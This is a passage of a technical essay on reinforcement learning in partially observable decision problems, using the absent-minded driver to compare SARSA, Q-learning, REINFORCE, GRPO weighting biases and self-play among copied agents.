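It remains unclear how good the policies are in general. According to *Does DQN Learn?* (2022), nobody had yet shown whether even basic Q-learning with a linear value function and ε-greedy exploration reliably improves on its initial policy. An earlier list of problems, *Open Theoretical Questions in Reinforcement Learning*, includes the puzzle that the parameters of ε-greedy SARSA have no fixed point yet don't diverge.

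Greedy learners can also abandon a correct deterministic policy. In *The Act of Remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) built a task in which every observation is the same and the agent earns a reward of 1 only by taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The agent can save its latest action in a memory slot, which is enough to produce the sequence. Q-learning nevertheless switched back and forth between this policy and one that earned nothing. If the agent starts with action 2 and saves it, its memory looks the same as it does two steps into the correct sequence, when the reward is one action away. Bootstrapping therefore gives this false start a value of γ, compared with γ² for the correct first action. Unlike in the driver's case, accurate Monte Carlo values would remove the incentive to deviate.

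### Choosing less sharply

Softmax choice avoids the sudden jump between policies. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. For the driver,

p = 1 / (1 + exp[(Q(leave) − Q(continue))/τ]).

A high temperature makes him choose almost at random, and a temperature near zero makes him almost greedy.

Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that both algorithms always have a fixed point in partially observable, episodic tasks if action probabilities vary continuously with the values. In the driver's case, suppose he learns his values while continuing with probability p, and softmax turns those values into a new probability of continuing. The new probability is above p when p is 0, below p when p is 1, and continuous in between, so it must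 equal p somewhere, which is a fixed point. Under ε-greedy choice, the new probability jumps from 1 − ε/2 to ε/2 at p = 1/3, so it may never equal p.

The temperature determines where the driver's fixed point lies.

| Temperature | SARSA: p | SARSA: payoff | Monte Carlo: p | Monte Carlo: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.342 | 1.017 | 0.665 | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 1.100 | 0.650 | 1.332 |
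| 1 | 0.468 | 1.215 | 0.581 | 1.311 |

As the temperature rises, the probabilities in both columns move toward 1/2. That hurts the Monte Carlo learner slightly but helps SARSA, whose values are so misleading that the driver does better by relying less on them. With Q-learning, p also lies between 1/3 and 1/2. The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. If we multiplied every reward by ten, a temperature of 1 would have the effect that 0.1 has now.

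Even when a fixed point exists, the learner may not reach it, and the policy there may not be good. In *Learning in a State of Confusion*, a thesis on robots with limited senses, Crook (2006) describes an example from Perkins and Pendrith with two possible policies. A softmax learner settled on the worse policy. An ε-greedy learner kept cycling between the two but spent most of its time on the better one.

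*A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (Perkins and Precup) gives a condition under which learning converges. The learner uses SARSA to evaluate its current policy fully before changing it. If every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy doesn't react too strongly to changes in the values, the learner reaches the same final policy from any starting point. How strongly the policy can safely react depends on the environment, which the learner usually doesn't know. Setting a cautious limit restricts how far the learner can act on what it has learned, and the theorem doesn't establish how good the final policy is.

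A temperature of 0.1 is too low for a driver who learns this way. If he starts with a fair coin, his successive probabilities of continuing are about 0.50, 0.16, 0.67, 0.02 and 0.54, with no sign of settling. At a temperature of 1, they go from 0.50 to 0.46 and 0.47, then stay close to 0.468. He could also keep the lower temperature and move only halfway to the new probability each time, which takes him to 0.388. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that small steps help because the values depend on the current policy's credences about the hidden state. A small change in the policy barely alters those credences, but a large one can make them badly wrong.

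### Early experiments

Despite these problems, greedy learners found good memoryless policies in several tests in the 1990s. Loch and Singh tested SARSA(λ) on four tasks and reported in 1998 that it could find the best deterministic memoryless policies. SARSA(λ) uses an eligibility trace, a record of recent observations and actions that lets a reward directly update the values of earlier observation-action pairs. In *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, Loch then used the same tasks to test how long the trace had to be.

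| Task | Hidden states / observations | One-step SARSA | Trace covering two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's grid world | 46 / 30 | Reached the goal only from nearby starts | Best policy, 416 steps in total over all starts |
| Space shuttle docking | 8 / 5 | Never reached the goal | Best policy, reward of 1.02 per step |
| Office navigation | 89 / 17 | Reached the goal in 51% of trials | Reached the goal in 77% of trials |
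| Parr and Russell's grid world | 11 / 6 | Best policy, reward of 0.024 per step | Best policy, reward of 0.024 per step |

Loch tried to construct a task that needed a longer trace and couldn't. Gözel's continuous control problem, in which a hidden push lasts about 20 steps, suggests that Loch's failure was due to the tasks available at the time.

The training schedule probably mattered too. Loch's agents explored on 35% of their steps at first and stopped exploring after 350,000 steps, and an agent that has stopped exploring no longer gathers the evidence that would make it switch. According to Crook, Perkins found that on Parr and Russell's grid world, SARSA(λ) was very sensitive to how it explored and did well only with the exact design from Loch and Singh's 1998 paper. An appendix to Perkins (2001), *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, gives an example in which SARSA(λ)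 with ε-greedy exploration never converges, even at λ = 1.

Crook ran 100 repetitions on Sutton's grid world, using agents that saw the eight squares around them, and counted the runs that learned a policy that reached the goal from every starting position. SARSA(λ) learned one in 99 or 100 runs, depending on the settings. At one learning rate, Q-learning learned one in 59 runs and one-step SARSA in 34, but at a lower rate neither learned one in any run. In *Consistent exploration improves convergence of reinforcement learning on POMDPs*, Crook and Hayes (2007) later got better results than SARSA(λ) on randomly generated problems by having the agent explore as if it had changed its policy, much like the driver who holds one choice for a whole trip.

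All these methods searched for deterministic policies. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh tested a method that learns action probabilities instead, a variant of Jaakkola and colleagues' method of improving a policy in small steps.

| Task | Best deterministic policy | Learned stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two look-alike states, R = 1 | −1 per step | Close to 0 per step |
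| Five-action version of rock-paper-scissors | −1 per round | Close to 0 per round |
| Parr and Russell's grid world | 0.024 per step | 0.047 per step |
| Assigning jobs to three servers | 87% of jobs placed | 95% of jobs placed |

In the five-action game, the opponent exploits any predictable pattern, and the best strategy plays two actions with probability 1/3 each and the other three with probability 1/9 each. The learner came within about 0.01 of each of these probabilities. In the server task, the learner saw the type of each new job but not how busy the servers were. The best deterministic policy sends every job to the server built for its type. The learned policy sent about a quarter of the most common jobs elsewhere and dropped less than half as many jobs as the deterministic policy.

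These figures come from single runs, though Williams and Singh report that repeated runs gave similar results. In the grid world, memory still helped more than randomness did. An earlier method that kept track of its likely position earned 0.12 per step.

### When the policy has to be deterministic

Some applications rule out a random policy. For example, a doctor may want to check a treatment rule as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A tree that gives different answers to the same case is hard to interpret. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) show in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that training such a tree directly by reinforcement learning amounts to searching for a deterministic memoryless policy.

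In the main test, an agent has to cross a grid of four squares. At each step it can either move or ask a question about its position, such as whether it is in the left half. It doesn't see its position directly and must choose based on the answers it has received since its last move. Its questions form the tests of the tree, and its moves form the endpoints. Each question earns a small reward, which was varied to change the trade-off between short trees and quick routes. Over the range of rewards tested, the best tree has the agent ask one question and then move right or down.

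Q-learning, SARSA and a policy-gradient method rarely found this tree, and mostly learned to repeat the same move without gathering any information. Versions that used the true position during training did better but still failed often. Kohler and colleagues then tried a wide range of settings at one reward level. Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs, compared with 50% when the policy could use the true position. Because these percentages include many poor settings, they are weak evidence of how often a well-tuned learner would succeed, but the gap between them is large.

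A second test supports the view that hidden information caused the failures. Kohler and colleagues replaced the grid with a classification task, in which the next case doesn't depend on the agent's answer to the last one. The agent can then predict what follows from the answers to its questions alone, so the problem is no longer partially observable, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. But the task is also simpler in other ways, since its actions have no lasting effects. The researchers advise against further attempts to train trees this way. They recommend either training an ordinary neural network first and fitting a tree to its behaviour, or fixing the shape of the tree in advance and adjusting its contents.

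## How do policy-gradient methods optimise the whole plan without a credence?

Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's action probabilities directly, in the direction that most increases the expected return of the whole episode. For the driver, this means following the slope of 4p − 3p² until it reaches zero at p = 2/3. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE and showed that its updates follow the gradient of expected reward in tasks with immediate reward and in some with delayed reward. REINFORCE needs only the agent's observations, its actions and the return that followed. It never estimates the probability that the driver is at each exit, though the thirder's weights appear if we rearrange its updates.

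### Why the hidden state drops out

Let J be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ. It is a sum over histories,

J(θ) = Σₕ P(h) u(h),

where P(h) is the probability of history h under the policy and u(h) is its payoff. The parameters affect J only through P(h), and the gradient of P(h) equals P(h) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σₕ P(h) u(h) ∇ log P(h).

P(h) is a product of two kinds of factor: the environment's probabilities, such as the chance that one state leads to another, and the agent's own action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so their gradient is zero, which leaves

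∇J = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)],

where G is the return of the whole episode, and aₜ and oₜ are the action and observation at step t. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by running episodes and averaging the quantity in brackets. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities. It doesn't need to know the hidden states either. They influence what the agent observes and what it earns, but the record of the episode already contains both.

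For the driver, we can use p itself as the parameter. The slope of log p is 1/p, so each decision to continue adds 1/p to the sum. Each decision to leave adds −1/(1 − p). If he makes 900 trips with p = 2/3, the typical totals are as follows.

| Trip | Number | Payoff | Sum of slopes | Payoff × sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 300 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | 200 | 4 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | −6 | −1,200 |
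| Passes both | 400 | 1 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 3 | +1,200 |

The total is zero, so on average REINFORCE does not change the best plan. For any other p, the same calculation gives 4(1 − 2p) + 2p = 4 − 6p per trip, which is the slope of his expected payoff.

The slope estimate from a single trip is noisy, since it is 0, −6 or 3 when the true slope is zero. Programmers usually reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, from G. This doesn't change the expected update, because each trip's sum of slopes averages to zero across trips: 300 × (−3) + 200 × (−1.5) + 400 × 3 = 0. With a baseline of 4/3, the variance of the driver's estimate falls from 12 to about 9.3. Replacing G with a critic's bootstrapted estimate is another common way to reduce noise, but it can reintroduce the errors that moved SARSA's driver to p = 1/3.

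### The same update, exit by exit

We can also add up the updates by exit instead of by trip. On the 400 nights when the driver tosses a fair coin, each decision to continue has a slope of +2 and each decision to leave has a slope of −2.

If we count by trip, the nights when he leaves at the first exit contribute nothing because their payoff is zero, and the nights when he gets home contribute nothing because the slopes cancel. Only the 100 nights at the motel contribute, at 4 each, for a total of 400. This is 1 per trip, which matches 4 − 6p.

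The total can also be computed exit by exit. At the first exit, the 200 decisions to continue led to payoffs totalling 500, so they contribute 2 × 500 = 1,000. At the second exit, the 100 decisions to leave contribute −800 and the 100 decisions to continue contribute 200, so the total is again 400. Dividing each exit's contribution by its number of arrivals gives 1,000/400 = 2.5 for the first and −600/200 = −3 for the second. These are the average gain and loss from continuing once instead of leaving at each exit. Averaging them with the thirder's weights of 2/3 and 1/3 gives 2/3, the advantage that CDT assigns to continuing. Multiplying this by the 600 arrivals gives 400.

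For any memoryless policy, the regrouped gradient is

∇J = Σₒ N(o) Σₐ ∇π(a | o) Σₛ [N(s)/N(o)] U(s, a).

The last sum is the score of action a under CDT with thirder credence. The same identity underlies the driver's learned action values. The slope, 4 − 6p, equals the advantage of continuing over exiting multiplied by the average number of exits he reaches, 1 + p.

N(o) appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so it cancels. Dividing visit counts by N(o) turns them into a credence, but REINFORCE does not do this division. If the policy never reaches an observation, the thirder credence there is 0/0, while the gradient is zero. Tewolde and colleagues therefore test a plan only at the observations it can reach.

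REINFORCE's average update is compatible with both EDT and CDT, so we can't tell from it which decision theory REINFORCE follows. Grouped by trip, the update is the slope of the score that EDT gives with double-halfer credence. Grouped by exit, it comes from the scores that CDT gives with thirder credence. The two pairings differ on large changes to a plan but match on very small ones, which are the only changes a gradient describes.

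The causal reading fits better once a method takes larger steps on the same data. PPO, the actor-critic method from Gözel's experiments, gathers a batch of episodes and then improves the policy several times before gathering more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes a version that multiplies each decision's advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The old policy still determines how often the agent reaches each situation and what happens afterwards, as CDT assumes.

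If the driver used a fair coin when gathering the batch, this objective is linear in p with slope 1, so maximising it would make him always continue. PPO guards against this by removing the reward for pushing a ratio beyond a set limit. With a limit of 20 per cent, he stops at p = 0.6 and gathers new trips, which give a slope of only 0.4. Once p passes 2/3, new trips give a negative slope.

### Equilibria as first-order points

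Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this identity separately. Piccione and Rubinstein observed that the expected payoff in such problems is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so its slopes can be compared with the value of changing a single decision. They also proposed that a decision maker might be able to reconsider only his current action, not his later ones. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extended this idea, known as the modified multiselves approach, to games with several players.

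Jaakkola and colleagues worked with average reward per step instead of payoff per trip. Their proof shows why a learner that improves its policy in small steps can treat its implicit credence as fixed. A small step changes the occupancy probabilities only slightly, and this change affects the average reward only when multiplied by the equally small change in the action probabilities. If the step is small enough, the learner can therefore choose a better direction for each observation separately and still improve overall.

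In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues showed that a plan passes the test of CDT with thirder credence if and only if it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the expected payoff. Here, these conditions hold when, at each observation, all the actions the plan uses have equal slopes and no unused action has a higher one. A plan for the driver meets them if the slope is zero, if he always leaves and the slope isn't positive, or if he always continues and the slope isn't negative. With the usual payoffs, the slope is 4 at p = 0 and −2 at p = 1, so the only plan that passes is p = 2/3, where the slope is zero.

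A KKT point need not be a maximum, even locally. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman to the driver's story. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit always gets the driver caught. She receives 1 if she escapes and 0 if she doesn't, while he loses 1 if she escapes. If he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

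p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upward in p, so one of her two definite plans always gives her a better chance of escape than randomising. But the policeman can predict a definite plan, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which each player randomises independently at every decision. Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if players control only their current action. In this game's equilibrium of that kind, she continues with probability 0.618 and he waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. She then escapes 38 per cent of the time, although leaving at every exit would raise this to 55 per cent. She is at the bottom of the curve, where the slope is zero, so a policy-gradient learner facing this policeman would move away after the slightest disturbance.

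Other KKT points are flat. In Tewolde and colleagues' example of an agent that earns 5 only by taking two different actions on two visits, suppose the agent always takes a third, useless action. If it instead took each useful action with probability ε/2, it would earn 5ε²/4 on average, or 0.000125 when ε is 0.01. The slope at ε = 0 is zero. REINFORCE would also never try the useful actions, so its updates would all be zero. If the agent starts with some randomness, it can move away from this plan, but slowly at first.

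### Starting on the wrong side

Suppose we change the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. His best plan is now to continue every time, which earns 2. His expected payoff is

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²,

with a slope of 4p − 1. If he starts with p above 1/4, policy-gradient learning takes him toward always continuing. If he starts below 1/4, it takes him toward always leaving, and he ends up earning 1.

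CDT with thirder credence approves of always leaving for the same reason. If the driver always leaves, he must be at the first exit, and if he continues just this once, his policy will make him leave at the second and earn 0. EDT with double-halfer credence compares whole plans and chooses to continue. REINFORCE also observes the payoffs of whole trips, but uses them only to estimate the slope of the expected payoff at the current policy. At p = 0.1, the driver passes both exits on one trip in a hundred, and those trips have too little influence to outweigh the nine in a hundred on which he leaves at the second exit and earns nothing.

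More starting points lead to the worse plan as the number of look-alike decisions grows. Suppose there are ten exits, the first pays 1, the other nine pay 0, and passing all ten pays 2. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the slope of the expected payoff is 20p⁹ − 1, which is negative until p reaches about 0.717. A driver who starts by tossing a fair coin at each exit will now learn to leave at the first one.

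Even EDT with double-halfer credence can miss the best plan when the agent must change its behaviour at two different observations together. Tewolde and colleagues' example has a second situation, which the agent can recognise. The agent earns 1 by moving there directly and then taking a safe action. To earn 5, it must take the two different actions in the right order and then choose the other action in the second situation. Changing only the first or only the second part of the safe plan gains nothing, so the safe plan passes both tests, although the best plan earns 5/4 on average.

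No fast algorithm can avoid these traps in every problem, unless some widely held assumptions about computation are wrong. Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if the agent has only one observation and the problem is three moves deep. This is hard because we can turn any polynomial in the action probabilities into a decision problem by letting chance pick one of its terms and having the agent make one decision for each factor in that term. Finding the best memoryless plan is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over these probabilities. If the agent has perfect recall, however, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

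Finding a plan that only has to pass the causal test is easier. Gradient methods can find one that passes to within a margin ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. The task is believed to be hard only when we demand extreme precision, in which case it belongs to the complexity class CLS (continuous local search). But deciding whether some plan that passes also reaches a given payoff is NP-hard again.

### Results on larger problems

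The 61 problems that Tewolde and colleagues assembled in 2026 give some evidence of how often gradient methods get stuck in practice, which worst-case results don't show. Some are random decision trees with payoffs between 0 and 1. Others are search tasks with privacy constraints, including a version of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss. The rest involve testing an agent in simulation. The largest trees have about 23 million nodes.

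The researchers ran each gradient-based method from 12 random starting policies and reported the median. A run ended when it came within a millionth of satisfying the KKT conditions, after 6,000 iterations, or at a time limit, usually four hours. Regret matching has no step size to choose. The researchers gave gradient descent, which here climbs toward higher payoffs, the best of four step sizes on each problem, and gave AMSGrad, a version that adapts its own steps, the best of 27 settings.

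| Method | Matched the best value any method found | Converged within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial global solver | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Regret matching+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero, and the predictive version uses the last slope as a forecast of the next one.

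Gradient descent looks worse in the percentages than in the payoffs. On the largest search task, it reached a payoff of 26.38 and regret matching reached 26.71, though neither had fully converged. On the simulation problems, all the methods that follow slopes reached the same payoffs. Some random trees produced larger gaps. In one with about 42,000 nodes, gradient descent reached 0.55 and regret matching 0.65, while the global solver found a plan worth 0.69 before running out of time. In another with about 35,000 nodes, gradient descent reached 0.95 and regret matching 0.92, while the solver found a plan worth 1.00.

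All these methods calculate slopes exactly from a full description of the problem, whereas REINFORCE has to estimate them from noisy episodes. The results therefore suggest only that bad local optima were uncommon or mild in these problems. The global solver couldn't handle the largest trees, so we don't know how close the best values found there are to the true optimum.

Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which the methods do arbitrarily badly. In one, the payoff depends on a single probability x,

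(xᵏ − ε)² / ε.

The payoff falls from ε at x = 0 to zero, then rises steeply as x approaches 1. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, always choosing the action gives a payoff of 8.1, but gradient descent from about 95 per cent of starting points ends at x = 0, where the payoff is 0.1. Regret matching also ends at x = 0.

Two further examples show that each method can outperform the other. If the payoff is proportional to (x − ¼)²(x − ¾)², gradient descent settles at x = 1/2 from nearby starting points and earns a ninth of the maximum, while regret matching jumps to one of the ends, where the payoff is highest. Regret matching does worse if the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)². This is the average payoff for an agent that makes four decisions it can't tell apart and earns 16 only if it chooses "continue" for the first two and "leave" for the last two. Tossing a coin for each decision earns 1 on average. Unless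 regret matching starts exactly at x = 1/2, its first step takes it to always making the same choice, which earns nothing, and it stays there because the slope is zero. Gradient descent reaches x = 1/2 if it starts close enough.

### Discounting the reward but not the visit

Many policy-gradient programs don't follow the gradient of the objective they are supposed to maximise. If that objective is discounted, a decision at step t should have weight γᵗ, because the rewards that follow it come at least t steps after the episode begins. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, point out that many programs discount the rewards that follow a decision but leave out this weight. They found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library leave it out, and that only one of the accompanying papers drew attention to the omission.

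For the driver, suppose the payoff from the second exit or the motel arrives one step later than the payoff from the first exit. His discounted objective is then γ(4p − 3p²), which still peaks at p = 2/3. At the first exit, continuing is better than leaving by γ(4 − 3p). At the second it is worse by 3. The correct gradient gives the second exit a weight of γp, while the common shortcut gives it a weight of p:

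correct: γ(4 − 3p) − 3γp = γ(4 − 6p)

shortcut: γ(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4γ − 3(1 + γ)p.

The shortcut converges to p = 4γ/[3(1 + γ)], which is 0.632 for γ = 0.9 and exactly 1/2 for γ = 0.6. The driver exits too often because the shortcut discounts the rewards of getting past the first exit but counts those at the second exit in full. In terms of credences, the shortcut uses the ordinary thirder weights but discounts payoffs from whichever exit the driver is at, whereas the objective discounts them all from the start of the trip.

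With only one parameter, the shortcut always follows the slope of some other function. Nota and Thomas prove that with two or more, there may be no such function. Their example has two states, each with its own parameter. If the updates were the gradient of some function, changing the first parameter would affect the second's update exactly as much as changing the second affects the first's. With the shortcut, these effects differ by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, so the learner is not following the gradient of any objective, discounted or not.

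The shortcut can even end up at the worst possible policy. In another of their examples, one parameter controls the choice in every state, as it would if the states looked the same. At the first choice, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 immediately and 100 later, while B gives 2 immediately and −100 later. Always choosing A earns a total of 99, and always choosing B earns −99. With γ = 0, the objective counts only the first reward, so the correct gradient also favours A. The shortcut gives both choices equal weight, and because A's advantage at the first is only 2 while B's at the second is 4, it learns to choose B.

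Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, but they explain that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 and above if episodes are long enough. They note that an agent has to use the same policy in states that look alike. Their results don't automatically carry over to complete algorithms such as PPO, which also reuse data and limit the size of each policy change. They acknowledge that methods with the shortcut work well in practice, and say the reason is still an open question.

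### Dividing by the length of the episode

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method used to train language models, makes another change to how much each decision counts. It samples several responses to the same question and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. It gives that advantage to every token (the short piece of text the model produces at each step) in the response. GRPO then divides the update for each response by its number of tokens, so every response counts equally, however many decisions it contains.

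Liu and colleagues show that this biases training. Shorter correct answers get a larger update per token and longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token, so the model learns to give short correct answers and long wrong ones. They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

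We can apply the same rule to the driver by dividing each trip's update by the number of exits he reaches and using the average payoff as the baseline. In the earlier example of 900 trips at p = 2/3, the average payoff is 4/3, so we subtract 4/3 from each payoff.

| Trip | Number | Total without division | Total after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 300 | +1,200 | +1,200 |
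| Leaves at the second exit | 200 | −800 | −400 |
| Passes both | 400 | −400 | −200 |
| All trips | 900 | 0 | +600 |

The update is no longer zero at the best plan, and it pushes p up. In general, the expected update per trip is

2 − p − 3p²/2,

which is zero when 3p² + 2p − 4 = 0, or p ≈ 0.869. The driver then earns 1.211 instead of 1.333. This is the same policy that we found for a table of action values that counts every trip equally and draws a fresh action at each exit. The reason is that the average payoff is also the average of the two table entries, weighted by how much each action counts. The update is therefore zero only when the entries are equal.

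Dividing by length also makes the baseline affect the expected update, whereas in ordinary REINFORCE it affects only the noise. Without a baseline, the expected update would be 2 − 3p and the driver would still settle at 2/3, because every trip that pays anything includes two decisions, so the division would just halve every nonzero update. Subtracting the average payoff gives trips that end at the first exit a negative value, which counts in full because those trips include only one decision.

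Liu and colleagues call their corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by length, and in their experiments this stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so a question with one correct answer in eight gets about 1.5 times the weight of a question with four. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave out the division by length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

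GRPO's division by response length may affect a model's overall performance less than it affects the length of its responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones. It repeated the comparison with the unbiased version of GRPO, in case the division explained the results, and found the same pattern.

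The comparison with the driver concerns only how the updates are weighted. A language model usually isn't absent-minded within a response. Liu and colleagues define the state at each token as the question plus everything the model has written so far, so no two tokens in a response come from the same state. Dividing by length therefore doesn't change the model's credence about where it is in its answer. A driver who could tell the exits apart would still learn the right plan under this rule. The full updates from short trips and the halved updates from long ones would both push him to pass the first exit, and all the updates at the second would push him to leave.

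## What do these results predict for agents that are copied or predicted?

When an agent shares its policy with copies, or with a predictor's model of it, it learns the best overall plan only if training credits each decision, including those made by the copies or the model, with the rewards that decision affects. If training leaves out some of these decisions, the agent can learn to defect against its copies, or to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and get a thousand dollars instead of a million.

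*Imperfect-Recall Games* treats several instances of one agent as a case of imperfect recall, because one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. The absent-minded driver becomes such a case if we place a copy of one program at each of the two exits, with the same probability p of continuing. Decisions at the first exit contribute 4 − 3p to the slope of the expected payoff and decisions at the second contribute −3p. The total is still 4 − 6p, so REINFORCE still leads to p = 2/3. If the training log omits the second exit, only 4 − 3p remains and p rises to 1. If it omits the first, only −3p remains and p falls to 0. The copy at the second exit is then right to leave, but the copy at the first exit also leaves, so the trip earns nothing.

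### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The players are copies of one policy, and each cooperates with probability q on its own random draw. To separate the effects of the two choices, write q₁ and q₂ for the two copies' probabilities. The first copy's expected payoff is

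3q₁q₂ + 4(1 − q₁)q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) = 1 − q₁ + 3q₂.

Cooperating lowers a copy's payoff by 1, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 3. Both copies cooperate with the same probability (q₁ = q₂ = q), so each copy's expected payoff is 1 + 2q, which is highest when both always cooperate.

If the training program treats the game as one episode with one return, REINFORCE multiplies that return by the log-probabilities of both actions. It then follows the slope of 1 + 2q, which is 2, and the copies learn to cooperate. If the program credits each action only with the reward of the copy that took it, the term 3q₂ drops out of the gradient, so the slope for each copy is −1 and both learn to defect.

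In the records of 400 games with fair coins, a copy gets 1.5 on average when it cooperates and 2.5 when it defects. Its partner gets 3.5 on average when the copy cooperates and 0.5 when it defects. Defecting therefore looks better if only the copy's own reward counts, but cooperating looks better if the two rewards are added together.

The choice of which rewards to credit acts like a choice of what the agent values. The copies' beliefs about which player they are do not explain the difference, since each copy is equally likely to be either. A follower of CDT who cares only about the first player's payoff calculates that cooperating changes that payoff by ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 on average, so it cooperates. One who cares about its own payoff, whichever player it is, loses 1 by cooperating, so it defects. The way the program explores also matters. If it drew one action for both copies, their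 actions would always match, and each copy would learn from its own rewards alone that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

### Language models that play against themselves

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against themselves with a version of GRPO that credited each player only with its own rewards. One task was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and actions neutrally labelled A and B. Every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it.

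In a second task, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand from rock-paper-scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Models trained on their own rewards sent truthful messages about their hands but still asked for all the coins, and averaged 27.5 per round. When Piche and colleagues trained both players on the sum of their rewards, the average rose to 49.9, close to the maximum. But when these models played against models trained on their own rewards, they got only 17.5, while their opponents got 50.6.

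Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. It credits player 1's action in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum runs over earlier rounds. If the game has gone well for player 1, the extra term favours actions that help player 2. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt player 2. The models learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. They averaged 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 when β was zero. A new model trained on its own rewards against a fixed opponent of this kind learned to cooperate with it.

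This cooperation depends on repeated play. A one-round game has no earlier rounds to sum over, so the extra term is zero and the slope is −1 again. The method was also somewhat unreliable, since two of eight training runs in the coin task ended in greedy play.

An ordinary language model's cooperation with its copy is only weak evidence about its decision rule. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the actions were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", larger models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square" instead, all four models tested showed noisy mixed play. Piche and colleagues used neutral labels in their experiments, which makes their results easier to attribute to the rewards.

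### Teams that share a policy

Summing the rewards turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same amount. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that when interchangeable players in such a game share a policy, and no small change to that policy improves the payoff, no single player can improve it by changing its own policy, even by a large amount.

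As with the driver, a small change to a shared policy rarely alters more than one decision at a time. So if one player could gain by switching to some action, shifting every player slightly toward that action would help the team, and the shared policy would not be a local optimum.

The guarantee covers only changes by one player. In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose between a group going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared policy is to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing its coin, the other can't raise that average by changing its own policy. But if one leans slightly toward home and the other toward work, the average rises, and it keeps rising as they lean further, until they always choose different groups and earn 2.

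Two copies of the driver have the same weakness if we assign them to the exits at random. With probabilities p₁ and p₂ of continuing, their expected payoff is

2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

At p₁ = p₂ = 2/3 the average payoff is 4/3, and neither copy can raise it by changing only its own policy. If one copy always continued and the other always left, they would get home half the time and the average payoff would be 2. A developer who fine-tuned just one copy would find no improvement and might wrongly conclude that none was possible.

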